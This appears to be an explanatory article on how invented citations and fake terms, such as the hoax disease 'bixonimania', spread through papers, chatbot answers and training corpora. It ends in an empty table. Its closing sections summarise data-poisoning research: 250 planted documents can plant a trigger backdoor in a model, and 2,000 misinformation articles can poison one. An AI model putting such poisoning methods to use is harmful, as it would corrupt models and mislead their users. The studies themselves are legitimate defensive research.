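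The reader also found that most of the references were different. Nine were to Routledge books, with various subtitles and years, and four were to entries in an Oxford encyclopedia, each with its own made-up DOI. There were at least 30 versions in all, which Google Scholar had evidently merged. The only clear candidates for copying were three identical references to an article in *Education and Information Technologies*, the version Williamson had found on the web.

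The 41 references include at least 30 versions, so at most 11 (27%) can be exact repeats of an earlier one. A larger study of the same title, covering 137 papers, similarly found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, Digital Humanities Now's summary of the study, describes the references as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

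The evidence suggests that language models invented much the same paper repeatedly for different people, although the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) says the phantom article came to have a "life of its own". Repeated invention can't explain every citation, however. A chatbot might copy the title from a web page and make up the remaining details, so references can differ even when the title was copied. The same model can also produce two identical references independently.

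### A test that the most successful fakes pass

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references for an excess of titles that match no known publication. They also counted references that they could match to no real paper but whose titles appeared in Google Scholar, either as a citation-only entry or in the text of another paper. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Judging by the scale of their graphs, it is between roughly 0.6% and 1.1% of references in PubMed Central and between 0.2% and 0.45% in bioRxiv. The share was well above zero before 2023 too, presumably because many of these references are to real but obscure works, so only the increase points to invented references.

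The increase is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Once Google Scholar indexes a single paper with an invented reference, the invented title can turn up in a search. Citation-only entries would therefore increase with the number of invented references even if nobody copied one. Zhao and colleagues mention this problem.

To keep such cases from passing as real, their main audit accepted a title as genuine if its citation-only entry had at least three citations or if the exact title appeared in at least three records. This rule keeps real works that no database lists from being counted as fake, and the researchers say they would rather count too few fakes than too many. But "Education governance and datafication", with 43 citations, would pass.

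The audit can thus miss the fakes that have spread most, and how many it misses is unknown. Zhao and colleagues got similar trends with a threshold of two citations, but that accepts even more fakes as real. A threshold of ten or twenty would have been more informative, though someone would then have to check by hand which titles that passed at three and failed at twenty were real but obscure papers.

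### What repeated misprints reveal

Copying is easier to detect when authors copy a mistake. In a comment under Retraction Watch's report on the Elsevier example, a reader who works on music and computing describes an unpublished poster from 1999 that a doctoral thesis cited as a paper. Hundreds of later authors did the same. Their citations changed the name of one of the poster's authors, Perrott, to Perot, Perrot and Parrot, and gave a duration from the poster as anywhere from 50 to 450 milliseconds.

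In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury counted the errors in citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The paper had 4,301 citations by late 2002, and 196 of them gave the wrong volume, page or year. There were only 45 different mistakes among these, and one of them appeared 78 times. It is unlikely that 78 authors independently made the same typing error, so most of them must have copied it from someone else's reference list.

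Let T be the total number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints. At least T − D of the authors repeated a mistake that someone else had already made. If one gives the other D the benefit of the doubt, the share of citing authors who took the reference from the original paper is

q ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

(Simkin and Roychowdhury call this share R, a letter used below for something else.) Authors who make mistakes may not be typical. *Theory of citing* avoids this problem by treating a misprint as a label. A reference with a wrong page number should be copied as often as a correct one, since the people who copy it can't tell the difference. Each of the 45 misprints was copied (196 − 45) / 45 ≈ 3.4 times on average. If correct references were copied at the same rate, there were 3.4 copies for each one taken from the original, and q is 1 / (1 + 3.4), again 0.23.

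People can also make a new mistake while copying. With N for the total number of citations, the formula then becomes

q = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) ≈ 0.22

which hardly changes the result. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, applied the method to twelve well-known physics papers and got values from 11% to 58%. They conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

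Simkin and Roychowdhury wrote in their first paper that only about 20% of citers had read the original. Many people objected that an author can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from elsewhere to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rule this out, but consider it the less natural explanation. The objection seems right in that their method measures copying rather than reading. It makes no difference for invented references, because nobody can have read the original.

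Other objections concern the numbers. Some authors repeat their own misprint across papers, and allowing for this raises the estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduces errors. The researchers looked up 88 misprints in the actual articles, and 16 were not there.

Critics also pointed out that two people can make the same mistake by chance. The first paper put the odds of this at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. That is far too low, since only 36 numbers differ from a given one in a single digit. The later version assumes one in 50. At those odds, chance would account for about four of the 78 appearances of the most common misprint.

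Older studies give mixed support. In one, six of seven papers that quoted a passage second-hand reproduced all three errors in the earlier quotation. In another, a well-known book gave the wrong title for a paper, and only 34 of the 148 papers that cited both works (23%) gave the same wrong title. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that many of the 148 may have copied the citation from another paper that had the title right.

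The study is also limited by its sample of twelve famous papers and its data from 2002 and 2003. An author who wants to cite a classic will find it in reference lists throughout the field. Less prominent papers are harder to cite second-hand, and for the journal *Physical Review D* the researchers estimated that an average of about 33% of citers had consulted the original. Many authors now import references from websites with one click, so they can share a misprint without having seen each other's papers.

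### A small model of copying

The following model is an illustration and not a result from any of these studies. Suppose that each appearance of an invented reference leads, on average, to R further appearances because somebody copies it. The first appearance produces R copies, those produce R² copies of their own, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

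Let R be the average number of later papers that copy an invented reference from each paper containing it. At R = 0.5, each invented reference ends up in two papers on average, counting the first. The average rises to ten at R = 0.9 and twenty at R = 0.95. If R is 1 or more, the expected number grows without limit. These are averages, so most invented references could never be copied while a few are copied dozens of times.

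The number of citations also depends on how often someone introduces the reference independently. With I separate introductions, the expected total is I / (1 − R). The Elsevier example had hundreds of introductions and an R close to zero. Each misprint in the Kosterlitz and Thouless citations was introduced far fewer times but copied often. On average, each misprint appeared 196 / 45 ≈ 4.4 times, which corresponds to an R of about 0.77.

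The best way to reduce the total depends on how much of it comes from copying. Warning labels on citation-only entries, for instance, would discourage copying. If they lowered R from 0.9 to 0.8, the total would halve, from ten to five. But if R were only 0.2 to begin with, eliminating copying would reduce the total by just a fifth, and it would make more sense to stop models from inventing the references.

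Nobody has measured R for machine-invented references. The value for misprints is a poor substitute, because authors copied misprints along with references to papers they had good reason to cite. The same calculation for "Education governance and datafication", which appears in at least 30 versions among 41 references, gives an R of at most 0.27. This assumes that every exact repeat is a copy and that nothing else is, and neither assumption is safe. Nearly all the citing papers were also less than a year old when the reader counted them, so papers that copy from them may still be in peer review.

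İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, the corrected audit of survey papers, calls the copying of invented references an open question and suggests using chimeric references to trace it. Anyone could get a page number wrong, but a reference that combines an altered title with the wrong authors and another paper's identifier is distinctive enough to search for in later papers.

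The whole combination would have to match. İlter found the same two invented co-authors on two different references in one survey, so a recurring name alone could mean that the software had produced it twice. One would also want to give several models similar requests, to see how often they produce the same reference without having copied it. The sample would have to be much larger than İlter's nine chimeric references, which at R = 0.1 should lead to about one copy in total.

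## How chatbots came to repeat a disease invented as a test

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Inventing the term herself meant she knew where it started, so its spread would be much easier to trace. She had been teaching students how language models work and found that few knew where the training data comes from. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system".

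Her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first post is dated 16 March 2024, and the preprints are dated 26 April and 6 May. As with neurocadmiumatosis, people planted the term, so the case tests only what happens to an invented disease once it is online.

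### The signs of fakery

The team wanted any human reader to notice the fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser", according to Osmanovic Thunström, and his university and its city do not exist. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial "with an r-BS design" in "fifty made-up individuals". It credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its sponsor "for its work in advanced trickery" and thanks two characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*.

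Other signs take some knowledge to spot. The "blue" light in the trial has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into types I to VI, but the preprint reports results for types Q to Z. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are invented papers dated 2023, before the disease had appeared anywhere.

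The preprint server posted the paper two days after receiving it. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American she had expected some kind of filter between such a paper and the chatbots, and was surprised not to find one.

### The citation in *Cureus*

The disease then appeared in a journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles under the eyes, at a hospital in northern India. *Cureus* published their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, on 27 November 2024. Patients with darker circles reported more screen time, and in discussing this the researchers wrote, "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They cited the second preprint by its full title, including "r-BS design".

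Banchhor and colleagues seem not to have read the preprint. It is about pink eyelids, but they define POM as brown or dark brown. It ends by calling for further research, which their paper describes as already "underway". Their reference to the preprint is accurate, however, including the web address. A model working from memory would be unlikely to get such an obscure reference right, so a person or a chatbot with web search had probably found the page.

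The editor-in-chief retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editorial staff had lost confidence in the paper's "accuracy or provenance" because of "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The authors disagree with the decision. The notice doesn't identify the other two references, but one may be an article on the concept of stress, which the paper cites as a source for a sign of thyroid disease.

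Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots treat bixonimania as more real than before. That may be true, but she would have to compare chatbots' answers to the same questions from before and after November 2024 to show it.

### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine, citing a report in *Nature*, quotes several chatbot answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini described it as "caused by excessive exposure to blue light". OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some questions named the disease, and others only described eyelids discoloured by blue light.

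Copilot's answer is weak evidence that it had found the team's pages, because "intriguing" and "rare" could describe any disease a model has no information about. The second preprint uses both words, but it came out in May, so Copilot can't have taken them from there. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence, because nothing in the disease's name suggests light or eyelids. The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, so an answer based on the name alone would more likely describe a mental disorder. Unless the question had already mentioned blue light, Gemini must have had access to the team's text.

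Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing the symptoms without naming the disease. The chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. This is the experiment's best evidence, because the chatbot supplied the name itself. But a patient would have had to get through several rounds of questions before seeing the term.

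The experiment lacks a control, such as a second invented disease that the team never posted. Without one, readers cannot tell how often a chatbot would have described bixonimania simply because the user had named it.

### Invented terms in clinical questions

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested how often that happens. They wrote 300 patient cases, each with one fabricated disease, symptom or test, and submitted them to six models. In a second round they added one line, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a reminder that the information might be inaccurate.

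The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it endorsed the false detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. An answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the term or left it out. On average, the models failed in 66% of cases without the warning and 44% with it, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). GPT-4o did best, failing in 53% of cases without the warning and 23% with it. The worst model, a smaller version of DeepSeek, failed in more than 80% of cases without the warning.

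If the fabricated terms had never been online, the models can't have learned them in training or looked them up. They treated the terms as real because the questions presented them as real. A chatbot that confirms bixonimania when a user asks about it by name may therefore have no information about it beyond the question itself. The exact rates from Omar's cases don't apply to a bare question, because those cases surrounded each false term with realistic clinical detail.

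Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said the warning cut the errors "nearly in half". The average error rate across the six models fell by a third, though GPT-4o's fell by more than half. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, had practically no effect. That makes sense if the most likely answer already treats the disease as real.

Warnings seem to reduce other errors too. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports on a later experiment led by Mount Sinai that used prepared clinical instructions rather than invented diseases. Brief reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and the rate fell in 19 of the 20 models. A warning could also lead a model to treat real but rare diseases as doubtful, so a hospital that adopts one should test it on those too.

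*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes Omar's 2025 test as not mimicking real-world use, citing "Intentional Misrepresentation". This is a fair objection to reading 66% as an error rate for everyday medicine, since doctors don't usually ask about diseases invented to deceive. But once a term like bixonimania is in a journal, a doctor can ask a chatbot about it in good faith, and the model then gets much the same question as in the test.

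Orthodontists have since adopted the same method. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* uses 100 questions, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist, so any substantial explanation of it must be wrong. It argues that simply counting such errors hides the danger, because a clinician can do more harm with a made-up treatment protocol than with a made-up citation.

### Discharge notes and Reddit posts

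Osmanovic Thunström presented bixonimania in a scientific paper with a named researcher and a university because she expected these details to make it more credible. Omar and colleagues examined whether a professional format matters in a second study, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. This time the false material was mostly bad advice rather than invented terms. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie* reports nine models and over a million prompts. It is unclear why the figures differ.

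The researchers used three kinds of text:

| Text | Where the false claim came from | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real hospital discharge notes | Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each | 46.1% |
| Social media posts | Physicians selected 140 examples from more than 760 posts | 8.9% |
| Simulated patient cases | The team wrote them and physicians checked them | Low |

Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The prompts asked the models to look for incorrect or fabricated information. A model told only to summarise a discharge note might accept more false claims, because its prompt doesn't ask it to check for them.

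Klang concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct. The table alone doesn't establish that, because the three kinds of text contained different claims. One discharge note recommended cold milk to a patient with a bleeding oesophagus, which sounds like something a doctor might say, while one of the social media myths involved rectal garlic. The simulated cases also weaken Klang's interpretation, because they were clinical too and the models accepted few of their false claims. A better test would put the same claim into a discharge note and a Reddit post.

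The researchers came close to this in another part of the study, where they kept the claim and changed the sentence introducing it. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports that the models accepted more false claims when the prompt attributed them to a senior clinician. Acceptance fell to about one in eight when the prompt described a claim as popular. So an appeal to authority has an effect of its own, which supports part of what Klang says.

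Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. Models with extra medical training were not reliably better, and one of them, MediPhi, accepted none only because it refused to answer almost everything.

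### Common Crawl or a web search

In Omar's tests, the prompt always contained the false claim. Chatbots sometimes mentioned bixonimania when the prompt had not, so they must have got it from the team's pages, either in training or by retrieval. Osmanovic Thunström points to training as the source. She told Scientific American that most of the data behind commercial models comes from Common Crawl, and that whatever goes into it will come out again as information.

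The chatbots' answers of April 2024 are very unlikely to have come from training data. The first blog post was then at most six and a half weeks old. In that time, Common Crawl would have had to capture it, and three companies would have had to add it to their corpora, train new models and release them, which normally takes many months. Two posts and a preprint or two are also very little text for a model to learn a term from. When researchers at NYU Langone tested the training route on its own, they corrupted 0.001% of the training data, which would be ten million words in a corpus of a trillion.

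Retrieval only requires a search engine to have indexed the page, which can happen within days. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Osmanovic Thunström says in the interview that chatbots are connected to the internet and take in information in real time. The answers from 2025 are harder to explain, because by then developers could have trained newer models on her pages.

The possible sources of an answer lead to different predictions:

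| Source of the answer | With web search off | In a model older than the term | If the question omits the name | If the team edits its pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The disease disappears | It can appear if search is on | It can still appear | The answer changes |
| Training | The disease remains | It can't appear | It can still appear | Nothing changes |
| The user's own question | The disease remains | It can appear | The disease disappears | Nothing changes |

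The simplest test is to describe the symptoms without naming the disease, once with web search on and once with search off. If bixonimania comes up only with search on, the chatbot is retrieving it. The team could also have changed "blue light" to "red light" on its own blog and asked again a week later. An answer that switched to red light would have shown that the chatbot was retrieving the information.

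The preprint server accidentally ran something like this experiment when it withdrew the second paper on 10 April 2026 for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), still lists the invented authors. *Nature* had reported on the hoax three days earlier, so a chatbot that stopped recommending treatment for bixonimania that week might have done so because it could no longer access the preprint or because it had found the news coverage.

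The training explanation can still be tested with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. A tester could ask "What is bixonimania?" to one model trained on text up to 2023 and another trained on text up to late 2025. Both might make something up, but if only the newer one mentions eyelids and blue light, it very probably learned those details in training. Models trained on text from after April 2026 are less suitable because that text may include the news reports.

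If newer models learned about the disease in training, the withdrawal and the *Cureus* retraction came too late to change what they learned. Both could help only with chatbots that look the disease up, and even those might find copies of the papers elsewhere.

### Data voids

Every newly invented term starts out as a data void, a subject with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever exists. In early April 2024, a search for "bixonimania" could find only pages by the team that had made it up. If the chatbots retrieved those pages, they relied on something so absurd because there was nothing else to retrieve. A search for sore, pink eyelids, however, would find many pages about conjunctivitis. This difference fits the order in which the chatbots suggested the two conditions.

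*LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suspected the network of "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with falsehoods to get them into training data or search results.

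The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five were about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and three were about false claims that major news media had widely debunked. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should turn up for all kinds of questions.

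Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Of those 34, 20 were answers to the obscure questions and 14 were answers to NewsGuard's questions, which were also very specific. None of the 96 answers about the three widely debunked claims linked to a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they could find little else on those subjects.

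This is good evidence about retrieval, though mostly for Copilot, which produced almost all the links. It is much weaker evidence against grooming through training, because a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim, so 17 of the 21 false answers had no Pravda link supporting them. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, judging by its rate of 13.5% in both cities.

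The researchers doubt that the models made up these false answers, because several chatbots gave the same ones. But the questions were based on the false claims, and Omar's results suggest that models often accept a question's premises, so several chatbots could have given the same answers independently.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate seeding and data voids can also work together. They think the Pravda network of websites isn't targeting voids, since it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material on every subject. Osmanovic Thunström created a void and filled it herself. Her handful of pages reached three chatbots within weeks, while the Pravda network got no links on three subjects that were already widely covered.

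## How errors in papers reach training data and when models retain them

A term goes through more steps when a model learns it in training than when a chatbot finds it by searching the web. Before training, developers collect the text, extract it from its file, filter it, remove duplicates and decide how much weight to give it, and the term can drop out at any of these steps.

Developers of commercial models keep most of how they assemble training data secret. The most detailed recent public account is *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and Dolma 3, the corpus the institute built for them. Other developers may prepare their data differently, but most start from the same archive, Common Crawl.

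### How much of a corpus comes from papers

GPT-3 is the earliest model known to complete the 1959 passage with "vegetative electron microscopy". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), about 60% of its training data was filtered text from Common Crawl, 22% came from another collection of web pages, and the rest was books and Wikipedia. The data included no dedicated collection of papers, so a journal article would have got in mainly as a web page. Google trained BERT only on books and Wikipedia, so its training data probably did not include the misread article, which is another reason its failure to produce the phrase means little.

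Later corpora include papers on purpose. *Common Corpus* (2025) notes that the Pile drew on arXiv and PubMed Central, and scientific text has since become a priority because it improves models' reasoning. The Pile is now offline, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) names the Common Pile as its replacement. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), the new corpus also takes papers from arXiv and PubMed Central. It also uses peS2o, a collection of papers from Semantic Scholar. Common Corpus, a separate project, finds most of its papers through OpenAlex.

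The share of papers in Dolma has grown a great deal. The original version had about 3 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and predicts), and 70 billion of these, or 2.3%, came from Semantic Scholar, according to *Facts Fade Fast* (2025). In Dolma 3, academic PDFs and arXiv papers together make up 14.4%:

| Source in Dolma 3 | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
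| Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The developers repeated text wherever the tokens used exceed the tokens available. The table has no separate row for PubMed Central, but its articles can enter the training data as PDFs or web pages.

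### From a journal's website to the training mix

Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages, adds three to five billion a month and leaves out anything that requires a login. For Dolma 3, the Allen Institute used the pages archived up to the end of 2024. It also sent its own crawler to academic sites and paper repositories, where it collected 238 million PDFs without bypassing paywalls. These crawlers are therefore likely to collect a fabricated term in an open-access paper or a preprint. If the paper is behind a paywall, they may collect only the abstract, but some abstracts also contain "vegetative electron microscopy".

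The arXiv part of the data is older than the rest and stops in April 2023. The institute took it from another group's corpus, whose makers had taken it from a third corpus. Although the institute released Olmo 3 in late 2025, the arXiv part would still include a paper posted before the cutoff and withdrawn in 2024.

Text extraction can pass on fabricated terms and also create them, as it did when it merged two columns of *Bacteriological Reviews*. The institute used a newer program, olmOCR, and dropped any document if the program failed on more than one page in 250. This should make merged columns rarer, but extraction still preserves false terms that an author typed.

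Invented references are a partial exception. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 3,001 papers in peS2o and found that only three had a reference section. An invented reference that appears only in the bibliography would almost never reach that corpus. Dolma 3 probably does contain many reference lists, because *Olmo 3* mentions no step that removes them.

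Filtering and the removal of duplicates cut the web pages drastically:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages collected | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The filters in the second row remove pages that are very short or very long, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or are not in English. A journal article in grammatical English easily passes these filters, whether or not its claims are true. OpenAI filtered more strictly for GPT-3, reducing 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl to 570 gigabytes. If the misread article came from Common Crawl, it passed this filtering.

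The institute then gave each remaining page a quality score. It trained a small classifier to distinguish examples of good text, mostly explanations from a question-and-answer forum and conversations with chatbots, from a sample of ordinary web pages. A page scores well if its wording resembles a clear answer to a question, whether or not the answer is right. A confident explanation of a nonexistent disease should therefore score higher than a messy discussion in which people doubt that the disease exists. The institute also increased the share of pages about science and technology, because models trained on such a mix did better in tests.

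*Olmo 3* describes no quality score for the PDFs. The institute removed those that contained private information, those that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, and non-English documents that an earlier filter had missed. After all the steps, 108 million of the 238 million PDFs were left. A paper from a paper mill would usually pass these filters, and a few tortured phrases among several thousand ordinary words are unlikely to get it removed.

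Developers can also filter by phrase. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that the makers of C4, an early corpus based on Common Crawl, removed every page that contained "lorem ipsum", a placeholder text used by designers. This kind of filter requires developers to know which phrase to look for, and they rarely do with a fabricated term.

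Removing duplicates reduces copies of the same page but hardly affects a term that has spread from author to author. The institute deleted repeated passages only if they were at least 500 bytes long. "Vegetative electron microscopy" has 30 characters, so papers that use it in different sentences all stay in the data.

Among near-copies of a web page, the institute kept the one that Common Crawl had visited most recently. If the archive has a journal's page from before and after a correction, the corrected page should replace the faulty one. But if another site has copied the faulty version and the crawler visited that site more recently, the faulty copy can replace the corrected page. The institute looked for duplicates separately among the web pages and among the PDFs and describes no comparison between the two, so one paper may appear in both forms.

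In the final step, weighting, the developers repeated the highest-scoring web pages within each topic up to seven times and left out the lowest-scoring ones. In their example, the top 5% appear seven times and the bottom 40% are removed. A fabricated term can therefore become more or less common in the training data, depending on how well written the page around it is. The developers did not repeat the PDFs in this way, and training used slightly less than one copy of each on average.

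### Searching a corpus for a phrase

If a corpus is public, anyone can check whether it contains a phrase. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine for this purpose, and infini-gram's *API Endpoint* explains how to use it for free. The search engine covers C4, The Pile, RedPajama, an earlier version of Dolma and the complete training data of several older OLMo models, with the largest of these training sets containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The page does not list Dolma 3.

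The engine is fast because it indexes the corpus in advance. It treats every position in the corpus as the start of a string that runs to the end, and sorts these strings alphabetically, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. A search then only has to find the first and last occurrence. This takes a few dozen steps even among trillions of tokens, and most searches finish in a fraction of a second.

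A user looking for a fabricated term first requests a count and then retrieves the documents, because the count alone does not distinguish the misread scan from papers that use the term or news articles that mock it. Combined searches can help separate these. For instance, a search for the phrase together with "retracted" returns only places where the two are within 100 tokens of each other, a distance the user can change.

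Each variant needs a separate search. The engine converts the query into tokens and finds only exact matches for them, so it would miss "Vegetative" with a capital letter, "microscope" in place of "microscopy", or a word that the extraction software split at the end of a line.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a phrase and finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, prioritizing long ones with rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they match the question and the answer. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds.

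This is useful to someone who doesn't know which words to suspect. For a known three-word term, a direct search is better, since longer matches may crowd the term out of the results. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the retrieved documents as the cause of an answer. A model may have put the same common words together by itself.

Nobody seems to have published a count of "vegetative electron microscopy", or of any similar nonsense term, in an open corpus. Snoswell and colleagues report that copyright takedowns have hindered attempts to reconstruct some commercial training sets. But C4, which was built from Common Crawl before GPT-3, is public and can be searched in less than a second. Finding the misread 1959 page there would confirm that Common Crawl captured it before OpenAI released GPT-3, which Snoswell and colleagues currently infer. Not finding it would prove little, because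 the makers of C4 and GPT-3 filtered Common Crawl differently.

### Retracted papers in peS2o

Retracted papers are easier to count because a public database lists them. Gracia compared the titles and years of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 with those of papers in peS2o, and estimated that the corpus contains 12,229 of the retracted papers, about one in three. In health and biology, the share is 48%.

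The estimate is 12,651 matches minus an allowance for false ones. A first check of 30 matches found five mistakes, more than Gracia had allowed for, but a larger check of 150 found only five. The true figure is therefore probably between 11,700 and 12,500.

For 79% of a sample of 145 of these papers, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. This percentage is less reliable than the count because Anthropic's model Claude did the reading and no person checked this part. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring instrument, though the work reports several failed checks and wrong predictions that promotional material would have omitted.

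Most retracted papers contain no fabricated terms. Among the matches, 27% of the retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results, and 7% cite falsified or invented data. Another 22%, covering about 2,800 papers, cite a paper mill or manipulated peer review, and these papers are the most likely to contain tortured phrases. For fabricated terms in general, the most useful result is that between a third and a half of papers enter the corpus.

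### How often models recall a rare fact

A model can be trained on a fact and still be unable to recall it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how recall depends on the number of relevant training documents. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about which city Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then asked models trained on those documents the same questions.

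BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers read 300 of these documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten may include only three or four that do.

Questions about obscure subjects do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who answered a similar set of questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the obscure ones. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice on C4, the second time after removing all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had had few, because the first model could not answer most of those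 either.

These models date from 2022, and the larger ones recalled far more than the smaller ones. Models from 2026 have had much more training and may need fewer documents to recall a fact. The corpora that Kandpal and colleagues compared covered much the same facts in similar proportions, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If this holds for fabricated terms, a term that is common in one corpus will tend to be common in the others.

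Models may retain a rare error even when the training corpus grows. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers mixed 82 books containing sentences from a speech-recognition test into the training data of several models. The models became more likely to generate those sentences, and the effect stayed about the same when the researchers added more of the other training text.

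### From 250 documents to 2,000 articles

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same thing with planted text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They measured how many planted documents it takes to make a model respond with gibberish to a certain string of characters, called the trigger.

They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each model's training text. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They did not see this effect with 100 documents.

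The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The outcome therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same was true in another experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. When the researchers continued training that model on clean text alone, the effect slowly weakened.

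Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone planted false statements, instead of a trigger, in 0.001% of a model's training data. They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and the model's harmful output increased by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the model's scores on standard tests stayed the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the change.

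This experiment is closer to the case of a fabricated term because the planted articles made claims about the world that the rest of the corpus contradicted. The effect was much weaker, even with eight times as many documents. If the number of documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, then the 0.001% threshold does not apply to a larger corpus. The same effect in a corpus ten times the size might still take about 2,000 articles rather than 20,000.

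### Twenty-two papers against these numbers

The best-known fabricated terms appear in far fewer documents than the planted text did:

| Term or experiment | Documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
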